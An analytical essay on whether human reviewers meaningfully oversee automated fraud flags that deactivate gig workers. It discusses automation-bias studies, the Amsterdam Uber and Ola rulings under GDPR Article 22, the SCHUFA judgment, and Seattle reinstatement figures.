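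Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer figures that were right. For deactivations, stable overall accuracy is little reassurance, because a wrongly accepted flag harms the worker. If a reviewer can close an account with one click but needs a written case and a supervisor's approval to clear it, fewer workers will probably be cleared.

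In the same experiment, participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Many false fraud flags are probably of the harder kind, because spotting them requires knowing, for example, that restaurants in a certain street are slow on Fridays or that a certain phone loses its position in tunnels. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, so a platform's choice of reviewers may matter as much as its protocol.

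In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make the experts' errors larger, though it did not lead them to follow wrong advice more often. Time pressure probably does more harm when the evidence is not on the first screen, such as when a reviewer has to open dozens of trips or wait for a driver's reply.

The two possible mistakes also have unequal costs. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that letting a fraudulent payment through cost the retailer three times its value, while blocking an honest one cost 0.8 times its value. The second figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. On these estimates, blocking a payment is cheaper than allowing it once the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or about 21%. A careful analyst acting in the retailer's interest will therefore block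 some customers who are probably honest.

A platform with plenty of drivers may face a similar calculation, since a driver's lost income doesn't count as a cost to the platform. The reviewer also has a personal stake. If they clear a fraudster, the losses may later be traced to them, whereas an honest driver whose account they close complains to customer support. This reasoning is based on incentives, not experimental results. Beck and colleagues found that a small bonus for accuracy changed nothing, but they did not test a penalty for only one kind of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, and that training should include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

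### The argument that oversight rules do harm

Results like these led the American scholar Ben Green to argue, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), that legal rules on human oversight may be worse than useless. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

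Green first claims that people cannot do what these rules expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add a person who approves everything. Stricter rules ask for reviewers who can overrule the system, understand it and weigh all the evidence, but Green doubts that people can do any of these well. People with the power to overrule often use it badly. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. Explanations can increase trust in recommendations that are wrong. Automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

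Green's second claim is that requiring human oversight that people cannot provide protects the system the rule was supposed to restrain. Managers can introduce faulty software because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green's example is the Detroit police, who arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

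Green wants to put the burden on the institution. Before a public agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could approve or reject the result. The same demand for evidence can be made of platforms, but public approval is harder to require because they are private companies.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies that studies of oversight show mixed results rather than uniformly bad ones, and that the sensible response is to work out the conditions under which it succeeds. Green's position partly allows for this. He mentions an evaluation of a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool that found staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and he considers it promising to have people decide provisionally before they see the software's suggestion.

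A large field experiment has since strengthened the reply. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied social workers in a US county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five discussed each report. In a randomly chosen part of the 4,681 cases, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20, based on past records, that predicted how likely the child was to end up in foster care. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

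The teams did not simply follow the score, since they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that having the score summarise a family's history freed them to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills credit two features in particular: the workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they decided as a group. It probably also helped that the workers knew what the score was based on and could ignore it.

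The experiment compared only social workers who had the score with those who didn't. The county could not let the algorithm decide alone, so the finding that people improved on it relies on statistical estimates of what the algorithm would have decided. The task also differs from fraud review. The social workers had a caller's report and used the score as additional information, whereas a fraud reviewer starts with a case the software has flagged as possible fraud.

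This evidence shows that people can sometimes supervise an algorithm well. It weakens Green's second claim less, since that claim holds whenever a company gets credit for human review without having to show that the review catches errors.

### What an overturn rate shows

The share of flags that reviewers reject, though the most obvious evidence that they think for themselves, means little without knowing the share of flags that are wrong. In an invented example, a platform has 100,000 workers, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. Its software flags 900 of the fraudsters and 990 of the honest workers. The software is wrong about only 1% of honest workers, but there are so many of them that 52% of the 1,890 flags are wrong.

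| Who reviews the 1,890 flags | Honest workers cleared (of 990) | Fraudsters cleared (of 900) | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who confirms every flag | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Someone who clears 5% at random | about 50 | 45 | 5% |
| Two such people, independent, who must agree on deactivation | about 97 | about 88 | about 10% |
| The same two, if the second copies the first | about 50 | 45 | 5% |
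| A careful reviewer who clears 80% of the honest and 5% of the fraudsters | 792 | 45 | 44% |

The random reviewer could cite about 95 overturned flags as proof of independence without having read a file. Adding an independent colleague nearly doubles the number of honest workers who keep their accounts, but only because each account now has two chances of being cleared by luck. The careful reviewer does far better but still closes the accounts of 198 honest people.

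Suppose the platform improves its software so that it flags the same 900 fraudsters but only 10 honest workers. A reviewer who got every case right would overturn 10 of 910 flags, or about 1%. In the first version of the example, a 1% rate would have been strong evidence of poor review. The careful reviewer from the table would clear 8 honest workers and 45 fraudsters, an overturn rate of just under 6%, which is hard to distinguish from the random reviewer's 5%.

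An overturn rate, even a high one, therefore means little unless one also knows how often the flags are wrong. In the second experiment with fraud analysts, the analysts approved 81% of the payments the software sent them, which is unsurprising because 85% of those payments were honest.

The example also supports Green's view that an organisation should fix an algorithm that needs frequent correction. Better software spares 980 honest workers a false flag, while the careful reviewer clears only 792, each of whom may already have lost several days' income to a temporary hold.

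### Tests of a genuine review

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally supervises a system but cannot, in practice, judge independently. The term means much the same as nominal review. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but it proposes measuring the time reviewers spend per case, the share of planted errors they detect, and how often they override the system or escalate a case. They warn that a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be working with a good system or may be treating approval as a formality.

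Planted errors are probably the best way to tell the two apart. In real cases, often nobody knows the right answer, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to establish whether automation bias influenced a reviewer. A tester can avoid this problem by slipping cases with known answers into the ordinary queue, such as copies of old files in which a driver later proved their innocence. Even twenty false flags would show a clear difference, since the careful reviewer from the example would clear about 16 of them and the random one about one. The test also needs some cases of proven fraud, because otherwise a reviewer who cleared everyone would get a perfect score.

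The seeded files have to look like the rest, and no real worker's account should depend on them. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also try harder than usual. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards but skipped most of the double-check. The hazard count alone would have given a better impression of the staff than their adherence to the procedure, so both are worth recording.

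In a blind second review, another reviewer sees the evidence but not the first reviewer's conclusion and, ideally, not the flag or the score. The tester can mix in accounts that the software never flagged so that the second reviewer doesn't assume guilt. Some disagreement between reviewers is a healthy sign. When the three fraud analysts studied by Jesus and colleagues judged a small shared set of payments without the score, any two of them agreed only 77% of the time. Those cases were difficult, but if Uber's first two reviewers had almost never needed the third, that would still be worth investigating.

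Time logs cost little to keep, and they can expose a review that cannot have happened, such as one that covers the records of forty trips in four seconds. When the time is plausible, it is weak evidence of how good the review was. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 55 seconds on figures whether they judged them correctly or not. The fraud analysts became faster in both experiments but more accurate in only one. A log of which documents the reviewer opened, and whether they contacted the worker, would be more useful than the total time.

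Finally, reviewers can record their reasons. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a field that reviewers complete in their own words. The platform should require it for every decision, because requiring it only when a reviewer clears a worker would make clearing harder, and Beck and colleagues found that people avoid rejecting a flag when doing so takes more effort. With written reasons, an outsider can check whether they contain anything beyond the flag. "Fraud confirmed according to protocol" would fit any file. Unless software wrote the note, only someone who had looked into the case could write that the courier waited 25 minutes at the same restaurant on nine trips and blamed the kitchen, and that the restaurant's own records confirmed this for two of the trips.

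## The 2023 appeal rulings and the penalty against Uber

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the drivers' appeals in the three cases from March 2021. In the deactivation case, Uber again relied on the review by its Risk team. The district court had accepted that argument because the drivers did not contest Uber's description of the review. The appeal court ruled that three of the four deactivations were solely automated decisions and that Uber had infringed Article 22.

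The deactivation case is ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, the wider data request to Uber is number 796, and the Ola case is number 804. Metikoš, in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note from June 2023, cites number 793 for the refusal of one driver's request, which fits the deactivation case. Zwenne and Groeneveld (2024), in *Opleiding praktische toepassing privacywet AVG*, quote number 796 on passenger ratings, a subject of the data request. WageIndicator swaps the two Uber numbers. Its entry on the deactivation case also concludes that there was meaningful human intervention in every case. That was the 2021 outcome, and it contradicts the entry's own reasoning.

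### What Uber failed to show

The judges readily found that some of Article 22's conditions were met. Deactivation significantly affected the drivers because they could no longer work through the app, and it had legal effects because Uber ended their contracts at the same time. The judges also found that Uber had profiled the three drivers, meaning it used personal data to analyse or predict their performance, reliability and behaviour. BDK Advokati reports that Uber had not sufficiently disputed the profiling.

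That left the human review. The judges did not call Uber's account of it untrue. They found that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and saw no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. In the English wording that the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court Chambers quotes, Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". (Jacob Turner, who wrote that summary, had advised the drivers' lawyer.)

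The judges also had no examples or figures of cases in which the Risk team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. Suppose Uber had shown that the team spoke to 400 blocked drivers in a month and let 90 of them back on the app. The judges could then have ruled out that the team simply confirmed every flag, which they could not do from a protocol alone. They would still not have known whether anyone had looked carefully at these three files, or how many of the other 310 drivers were innocent.

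Uber's privacy notice was hard to reconcile with its defence. During the period the court examined, Uber told users in the notice that it used automated decision-making, for example to deactivate people found to have committed fraud. Companies often word such notices broadly, and the drafters may have meant a process that software starts and a person finishes. Still, a driver who read the notice had good reason to think that software made the decision.

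Eurofound summarises the ruling as a finding that the reviews "are only a symbolic act", which goes further than the court did. An employee in Kraków may have read all three files carefully and left notes that Uber never brought to court. Uber had overstated the 2021 judgment in the opposite direction. Both judgments depended on what one side had failed to contest or explain, and neither reliably shows how the Risk team normally works.

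### Who has to prove what

Zwenne and Groeneveld ask whether the ruling reverses the burden of proof. In Dutch civil procedure, a party that relies on a fact must prove it unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. The GDPR's accountability principle may be such a special rule.

About three weeks earlier, in a collective case against Facebook, the Amsterdam District Court had held that the company had to prove that it processed data lawfully and had informed its users properly. In a passage that Zwenne and Groeneveld quote, the court added that the relevant facts lay mainly within the company's domain. The gap in knowledge is greater for an Uber driver in London, who knows even less about a fraud team in Poland than a Facebook user knows about a pop-up window.

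The appeal judges in the Uber case may not have needed to shift the burden of proof to Uber, since a court can instead decide that a denial has too little detail to count. BDK Advokati's account suggests this reading, because it describes a company that explained too little. A platform that only describes its procedure loses either way. The burden of proof would matter if Uber produced full case notes that the driver could neither confirm nor refute. If Uber bore the burden, it would have to convince the judges that the notes recorded a real investigation, whereas any remaining doubt would help Uber if the driver bore it.

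### The driver who had an interview

One of the four drivers lost. Uber said it had held a personal interview with him before deactivating his account, and nobody disputed this. The judges thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. Uber's message to him also described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics.

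Of the four drivers, only the one who lost had been interviewed. Four cases are little evidence that a platform passes the test by hearing the worker, and the 2018 guidelines do not require an interview. But the judges treated the lack of contact with the other three drivers as a sign that the review had no substance, and the examples they found lacking were of conversations. BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to state their view before the decision.

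Article 22 lists the worker's right to be heard among the safeguards for lawfully automated decisions. In the Amsterdam case, the court treated the fact that Uber had heard one driver as evidence that its decision about him was not automated. He could therefore neither rely on Article 22 nor demand an explanation of the software, which left him with fewer rights than the three drivers Uber had not heard.

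An interview is useful as evidence because it can reveal an innocent explanation that the trip data do not contain. It is also one of the few parts of a review that an outsider can witness. Drivers know whether anyone called them, but not how long an employee spent on their file.

Relying too heavily on whether the worker was interviewed would lead to mistakes in both directions. Some good reviews need no interview, as when a reviewer finds from the records that a whole district lost its GPS signal that evening and clears the courier without a call. An interview can also be a formality in which the caller reads out the accusation, waits for the driver to finish talking and records a decision that somebody had already made. If a short call is enough to avoid Article 22, platforms have a good reason to add one.

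Nobody disputed that the interview had taken place, but that is weak evidence that the driver's answers could have changed anything.

A better test would be what the reviewer did with the worker's answers. Suppose a driver is flagged for a long series of very short trips with the same passenger, and explains that the passenger is a patient who goes to physiotherapy twice a week. A serious reviewer will check the times and addresses, and may contact the passenger. The reason on file should then differ from the one that came with the flag, even if the reviewer still closes the account. Platforms could record the accusation as the worker heard it, the worker's answer, and what the reviewer did to check it. An outsider would learn far more from these records than from a list of interview dates.

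### Ratings and fraud scores

In the other two cases, the judges looked at what the software produces before any reviewer sees it. The drivers in the second Uber case wanted to know how Uber matches drivers with passengers, calculates fares and averages ratings. WageIndicator reports that Uber had accused six drivers in that case of fraud or other harmful activities and deactivated them. On appeal, the court granted most of what the drivers in the three cases had asked for.

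Uber argued that passengers give the ratings and that it only calculates the average. The judges noted that Uber's privacy statement allowed it to deactivate a driver based on the combined ratings, and concluded that setting the average significantly affects drivers, even if indirectly. A driver whom a platform removes for a low average can therefore ask how the platform calculated it, including which ratings it left out.

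In the Ola ruling, the judges applied similar reasoning to the fraud probability score. They found that the score affected the drivers significantly, even though Ola told them it had by then placed them in the segment "not suspicious". The judges reached this finding because Ola's decision to take further measures against a driver depended on the score, and because a bad score amounted to a serious accusation that could have heavy consequences outside the company.

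One driver explained those consequences at the hearing, and Ola did not dispute his account. The company could report drivers to the licensing authority, Transport for London, which could withdraw their licences. Ola had once suspected this driver of fraud, and he had great difficulty getting the suspicion removed from its system.

The district court had found no proof of a significant effect, but the appeal judges concluded there was one without deciding how Ola's staff used the scores in each case. This makes a significant effect much easier for a driver to prove, since nobody has to reconstruct an employee's reasoning.

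The drivers had also asked about their "earnings profile". Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* describes the profiles and scores as inputs to automated decisions about work and pay. (The headline is wrong, as the drivers had sued over their data and the judges did not rule on their employment status.) If a profile helps determine who gets which rides, a driver may lose income every day without being notified.

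Access to data can reveal such effects. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its collective claim against Uber over pay and ride allocation, relies on trip data obtained through access requests. From this data, the economic consultancy Oxera estimated that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. WIE International commissioned this provisional estimate, so the court will have to test it. But trip data cannot show in the same way whether a reviewer read a driver's file.

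### Trade secrets and fraudsters

Uber and Ola objected that an explanation would help fraudsters get around their controls, and Uber added that competitors could take advantage of the information. The judges answered that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others limits only the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to information about automated decisions. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR does let a company refuse such information to protect others, but Metikoš stresses that the refusal must be necessary and proportionate. The judges considered a complete refusal neither, because Uber and Ola could have explained part of their systems and kept the rest confidential. According to Turner's summary, the court also weighed the harm that unexplained dismissals and penalties do to workers.

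The companies had to disclose the factors in the decision and their weight "at an aggregate level". They also had to explain enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that the GDPR required companies only to give general information about a system in advance, not to explain particular decisions. Metikoš reads the rulings as arguably requiring more, because nobody can understand the reasons for a decision from a description that would fit every driver.

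Uber might tell a driver, for example, that an unusual share of cancelled trips counted most in its decision and that logins from two devices counted less. The driver could answer that the passengers had not turned up and that he had bought a new phone. A fraudster would learn that cancellations matter, which most would have guessed, but not how many the software allows. The driver would still need to know which trips Uber counted, and the right to access his own data would help him more with that than knowing how much weight each factor had.

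The secrecy argument applies less strongly to the reviewers' work. Uber could have defended its human review without revealing the thresholds in its fraud rules, for example by showing the court that an employee compared three trips with the GPS record, called the driver and asked a colleague for a second opinion.

### The penalty of October 2023

Six months later, two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, returned to the Amsterdam District Court because Uber had not given them the explanation. On 5 October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling and owed the drivers €584,000. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that a further €4,000 would be due for each day until Uber complied. At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of penalties.

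According to the union, Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review and argued again that the decisions had not been automated. In April, the appeal judges had found that Uber had not explained what the reviewers did. By October, they had already settled whether the decisions were automated, and Uber owed the drivers an account of the software, including its profiling, factors and logic. The judge rejected Uber's attempt to reargue the first case.

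The judge also refused to cap or suspend the payments, because high penalties without a limit could give Uber enough incentive to comply. She wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information "because it does not want to give an insight into its business and revenue ...". ADCU, which had backed the drivers, reports this as a question the judge raised. Uber maintained that it was protecting its security and trade secrets.

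The penalty stood at €584,000 on the day of the ruling, and the final amount depended on how long Uber took to comply. Eurofound's entry on the appeal lists the October ruling as its only update and mentions no further appeal or settlement. In 2021 the district court had trusted Uber to comply without a penalty. After the appeal, two drivers with a judgment in their favour still had to go back to court to find out why software had flagged them.

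### When a human takes part, the explanation lapses

The appeal judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to information about the logic of a decision only when the decision is solely automated under Article 22. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the right does not apply, even if the decision relied mostly on software. The three drivers therefore had a right to an explanation only because Uber's reviewers had not taken a real part in the decisions. Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory for this reason.

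The judges admitted that the Dutch text of the provision could also cover partly automated decisions, but they chose the narrower meaning based on the English and French texts. Metikoš replies that those texts are just as ambiguous. A company must give meaningful information "at least in those cases", and "those cases" may refer to all automated decision-making or only to the kind that Article 22 describes.

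In a second argument from the wording, the judges noted that Article 15 refers to profiling under paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, but paragraph 4 does not mention profiling. They concluded that the reference could not be there only to explain that word. Metikoš points out that the title of Article 22, which also covers paragraph 4, mentions profiling. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention solely automated decisions either, so the argument counts equally against the court's own reading. The guidelines the judges also relied on confirm a right to information about solely automated decisions but do not rule out a wider one.

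The Austrian data protection authority had taken the wider view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš would like that view to prevail, but he concedes that the Amsterdam judges' reading is understandable because the provision is unclear. He also worried that the EU's draft AI Act at the time gave the people affected no right to an explanation.

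Under the narrow reading, the fourth driver lost his claim to an explanation of the software because he had been given an interview. Yet a driver who gets a genuine hearing needs to know why the software flagged him, perhaps more than anyone, since a good answer could still save his account. If the software wrongly treats every trip on a certain route as suspicious, the reviewer may not notice the error, and a driver who hasn't been told the reason for the flag can't point it out.

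The court's reading is defensible, but only if the reviewer's reasons are independent of the software's output. When a person decides and can give reasons, the worker can challenge those reasons, and how the software works may matter less. A hotel that refuses a guest after reading a bad review does not normally have to explain how the website sorts its reviews. But a fraud reviewer who writes "unusual trip pattern" has repeated the software's output, and the driver still does not know what was unusual about the pattern.

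### A score as the decision

Eight months after the appeal rulings, the EU's highest court took another approach to automated processes in which a person takes the final step. OQ v SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks, which then decide whether to lend. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

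The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Dutch text that Zwenne and Groeneveld quote sounds a little stricter, since it requires that the contract depend mainly ("hoofdzakelijk") on the score. The judges feared a gap in protection if calculating the score could not count as a decision, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

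The court also confirmed the 2018 guidelines' view that Article 22(1) is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This weakens the idea, prominent in the 2021 judgment, that a platform may wait until a driver proves that something is wrong with its process.

A Risk team reviewer's use of a fraud flag looks similar to the bank's use of the score. Software assesses a person, and someone else uses the result, in this case to end a contract. If the reviewer draws strongly on the flag, the flag might itself count as the decision, and the reviewer's signature would no longer take it outside Article 22. The platform would then need one of the exceptions and would have to explain the logic of the flag. That would fill much of the gap that worries Metikoš.

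The court did not say this about platforms, though, and Uber's situation differs from SCHUFA's. SCHUFA and the bank are separate companies, whereas Uber both produces the flag and employs the reviewer. A driver can address all questions to one company, so the gap in protection that concerned the court is smaller. SCHUFA's score is also a probability, while Uber's software applies dozens of rules, and a broken rule is not obviously equivalent to a probability score. But the risk of evasion is at least as great inside one company, which can design the flag, write the reviewer's instructions and set how much time the reviewer has for each case.

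Deciding when a deactivation draws strongly on a flag is harder. It cannot be enough that the flag led a reviewer to open the file, because that is true of every fraud deactivation, and even the most careful investigation would then count as automated. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The equivalent for a platform would be that nearly every flag ends in deactivation.

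Even that figure can mislead. In the invented example of overturn rates, the careful reviewer confirms about 56% of the flags from the first version of the software and 94% of those from the improved one. A court that looked only at the percentages might conclude that the reviewer had stopped thinking, although only the software had changed.

To measure how much a reviewer depends on the automated flag, a court would need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. That would require something like a blind second review or test files with planted false flags. Reviewers who confirm the false flags almost as often as true ones are drawing strongly on the flag, however that phrase is interpreted.

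The Ola ruling may apply more broadly than SCHUFA. The appeal judges found a significant effect because the fraud score determined whether Ola took further measures. They did not require that the measures almost always followed or that the driver lost his account. A flag that only sends a file to a reviewer could therefore qualify. If every such flag needed an exception under Article 22, a platform would gain little from a thorough review, and it would have to justify even the checks that clear the driver. The SCHUFA condition is more sensible, but a driver can hardly prove from outside the platform that it is met.

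SCHUFA might also have changed the result for the fourth driver. His interview showed that a person had taken part, but not that the person had decided independently of the flag. Under SCHUFA, he could have argued that the flag had determined the outcome before the interview began. To succeed with that argument, he would have needed figures on how often drivers in his position were reinstated after an interview, and Uber had given the court none.

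## What workers' records, regulators and appeals show about reviews in practice

Evidence from outside the Amsterdam courtroom includes a few figures on how often drivers get their accounts back, some files that workers obtained about themselves, and Italian inspectors' observations of a delivery company's employees using the system that closes accounts. Nearly all of it comes from workers in dispute with a platform or from platforms defending themselves, so it is more useful for understanding how reviews go wrong than for estimating how often that happens.

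### What workers found when they asked for their files

James Farrar's group, Worker Info Exchange, processed more than 500 data access requests in eight months for its report *Managed by Bots* (2021), on behalf of people working for Amazon Flex, Bolt, Deliveroo, Free Now, Just Eat, Ola and Uber. Computer Weekly's *Gig economy algorithmic management tools 'unfair and opaque'* quotes the group's view that, under Article 22, employers can "claim superficial human review to rubber-stamp unfair machine-made decisions".

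The requests support that verdict less strongly than their number suggests, because some platforms sent incomplete replies. Privacy International, a partner in the campaign, reports in its article of the same name, *Managed by Bots*, that some companies withheld location data or guidance documents, and that some acted only after numerous complaints to the data protection authority. A file with no trace of a reviewer may mean that nobody reviewed the case, that the reviewer left no note, or that the platform withheld the note, as the Amsterdam court had allowed Uber to do that March. The group that made the requests was also acting for workers who had come to it for help, and they may have had more trouble with their platforms than most.

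One case from the same group is more informative because it concerns an error that could be checked. In January 2025, Worker Info Exchange (2025) wrote that Deliveroo had fired a courier for taking too long. It said the data showed three flagged rides, and that the human reviewer had missed that the courier reached the restaurant within seconds on one of them. If so, the reviewer could have spotted the problem without calling the courier. But this is the group's own reading of the data, and the courier could still have been slow on the way to the customer. Checking whether the reviewer overlooked anything would require the times for the whole ride.

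### Failed face checks

Uber promised extensive human review of failed face checks, which should be the easiest flags to review. Engadget's *Uber to face UK tribunal over 'racially discriminatory' facial recognition systems* reported that in 2021 the company said its identity check included "robust human review" and that it suspended no account solely because of AI. Uber also said that disputed results often went to a panel of three people, and to a second panel if the first could not agree, according to Biometric Update's *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system*. Drivers could also choose human checking from the start, which Uber said involved "a minimum of two human expert reviews", as quoted in IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software*. Cities Today reported that anyone Uber removed could appeal to another human reviewer.

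Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, lost his account after the software failed to recognise him. He appealed and insisted that a person look at his photos, but according to his account in Gizmodo, this did not help. "You feel like you're working for a computer", he said. He took legal action, and the company settled out of court. Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver after its AI facial recognition tool discriminated against him* reports that he got his account back and still works for Uber Eats.

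The case ended in a settlement, so it doesn't establish which part of the review failed. Perhaps nobody looked at the photos, or perhaps two or three people did and agreed with the software. Strangers' faces can be hard to match, and the software's verdict may have influenced them. His reinstatement suggests that Uber no longer believed someone else had been using his account, although companies also settle to avoid the expense of a hearing.

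Huck's *Inside the fight against Uber’s ‘racist‘ facial recognition tech* describes how a driver, whom Huck calls Hasan, failed an automated check in April 2021, lost access for 24 hours and sent a second photo. Uber then deactivated him and wrote that its team had "conducted a thorough investigation". Hasan had chosen the automated option for the first check, but that does not settle whether a person looked at the second photo.

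Fourteen British workers told Wired that they had lost their jobs after the software failed to recognise them, according to Biometric Update's *Uber workers allege flawed face biometrics prompted their firing*. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain claimed at least 35 such cases besides that of the driver it was supporting. These reports show that the problem was not confined to Manjang, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many checks Uber ran and how many of the failed checks had caught an impostor.

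Court decisions are stronger evidence, because magistrates have no stake in the outcome. Uber has to report dismissals to Transport for London, which Computer Weekly understood should then reconsider the driver's licence. Farrar said his union had won at least ten appeals against licensing decisions that cited Uber's identity checks. The union presumably picked cases it expected to win, and he did not say how many it lost. But in those ten, a magistrate heard the driver and was not persuaded that he should lose his licence.

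According to Personnel Today, at least one worker got back on the app only after he told his story to a journalist, who called Uber's press team. Someone at the company evidently had the authority to reopen the case, which raises the question of what earlier reviewers had looked at. Such reversals may never enter a platform's appeal statistics.

Uber had good reason to check identities. A fault in its systems had let drivers with faked identities carry out more than 14,000 trips in London. Those trips were uninsured, and some of the drivers had no licence. In September 2020 a court renewed Uber's licence on condition that it could confirm who was driving, though Transport for London said it had not required facial recognition for this. A reviewer who approves an impostor puts passengers at risk, so some caution is justified, but it is harder to justify making a driver wait months for someone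 to check two photographs again.

### Reinstatements in Seattle

The best figures on what happens when deactivated drivers get a representative come from Seattle. From July 2021, a city ordinance let Uber and Lyft drivers challenge a deactivation through a resolution centre run by the Drivers Union. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) draws on a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16 and the records of about 1,400 cases. The union helped the researchers find drivers but did not pay for the study. The case records are the most valuable evidence because they don't depend on which drivers chose to answer a survey or on what they remembered.

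Yoon-Hendricks (2023) reported in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* that about 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back. More than half of the cases concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned document where the platform wanted the original. A driver who renews an expired licence gets the account back even though the platform was right to block it, so a reinstatement does not necessarily mean that the earlier review was wrong. Uber pointed out that regulations require it to restrict drivers whose documents are not in order.

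Paperwork cannot explain all of the reinstatements, however. About 44% of the deactivations concerned safety, including passengers' complaints and reports of reckless driving. If the drivers who received help had the same mix of cases as everyone at the centre, 440 of every 1,000 had safety cases and 800 were reinstated. Even on the assumption most favourable to the platforms, that all 560 of the other drivers were reinstated, the remaining 240 must have had safety cases. That would mean that about 55% of the safety deactivations were reversed, which is hard to reconcile with a first review that had gathered and weighed the evidence.

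Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when, by his account, a drunk passenger was sick in his car and then attacked him with her phone while he photographed the damage. He drove off and the women called the police, who soon dropped the matter and found him not at fault. Uber had already closed his account. He got no answer for months, until the centre helped him get one the following March. Uber restored his account in August, almost a year after deactivating it. A reviewer who had phoned him or asked about the police inquiry would have had most of the relevant facts within days.

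Drivers who were eventually successful had been suspended for a median of 111 days. This is arguably worse for the platforms than the 80% figure, because the delay reflects badly on them whether or not the original block was justified. If the only problem was a scanned document, a competent reviewer should have resolved it in an afternoon.

Lyft objected that the study looked only at the resolution centre and ignored the other ways to request a review. This is a fair criticism of the 80% figure, because drivers whose problems Lyft's own staff solved within a day had no reason to go to the union. The centre therefore handled a disproportionate number of cases where the ordinary channels had failed. But that also makes the figure more damaging, since these were often cases that Lyft should have caught in its own appeals. The researchers found that call centres and local offices were frequently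 unhelpful, particularly to immigrants who did not speak or read English as a first language.

Lyft also said that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business, which is probably true when drivers are scarce. Uber told the newspaper that its process was rigorous and "controlled by humans". But neither company explained in its statement why so many drivers needed a union to get back to work.

The study also found that platforms deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. The researchers concluded that platforms deactivated drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. Some drivers in the focus groups said passengers had invented complaints or complained out of racial bias. A reviewer who treats every complaint the same way can still pass on passengers' prejudice if they don't check whether the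 complaints are true.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues write in their introduction that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal, which is a broader claim than the study supports. Later in the paper they restrict the figure to drivers who qualified for representation, which is much closer to what the original researchers measured. The rate for the community organisation in Minnesota was only about 12%, though its drivers did not necessarily have weaker cases. The Seattle centre was backed by an ordinance and could take a company to arbitration, so platforms had more reason to look at a file again.

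### What a union does with a contested case

Washington State replaced the Seattle scheme with a statewide one in 2023, under a law that Uber, Lyft and the union all supported. Uber's agreement covered about 35,000 drivers, who could appeal after losing access for three days or more. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that drivers could not appeal if Uber had deactivated them for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination or driving under the influence. The agreement therefore produces no figures on how often appeals reverse deactivations for suspected fraud, the accusation at issue in Amsterdam.

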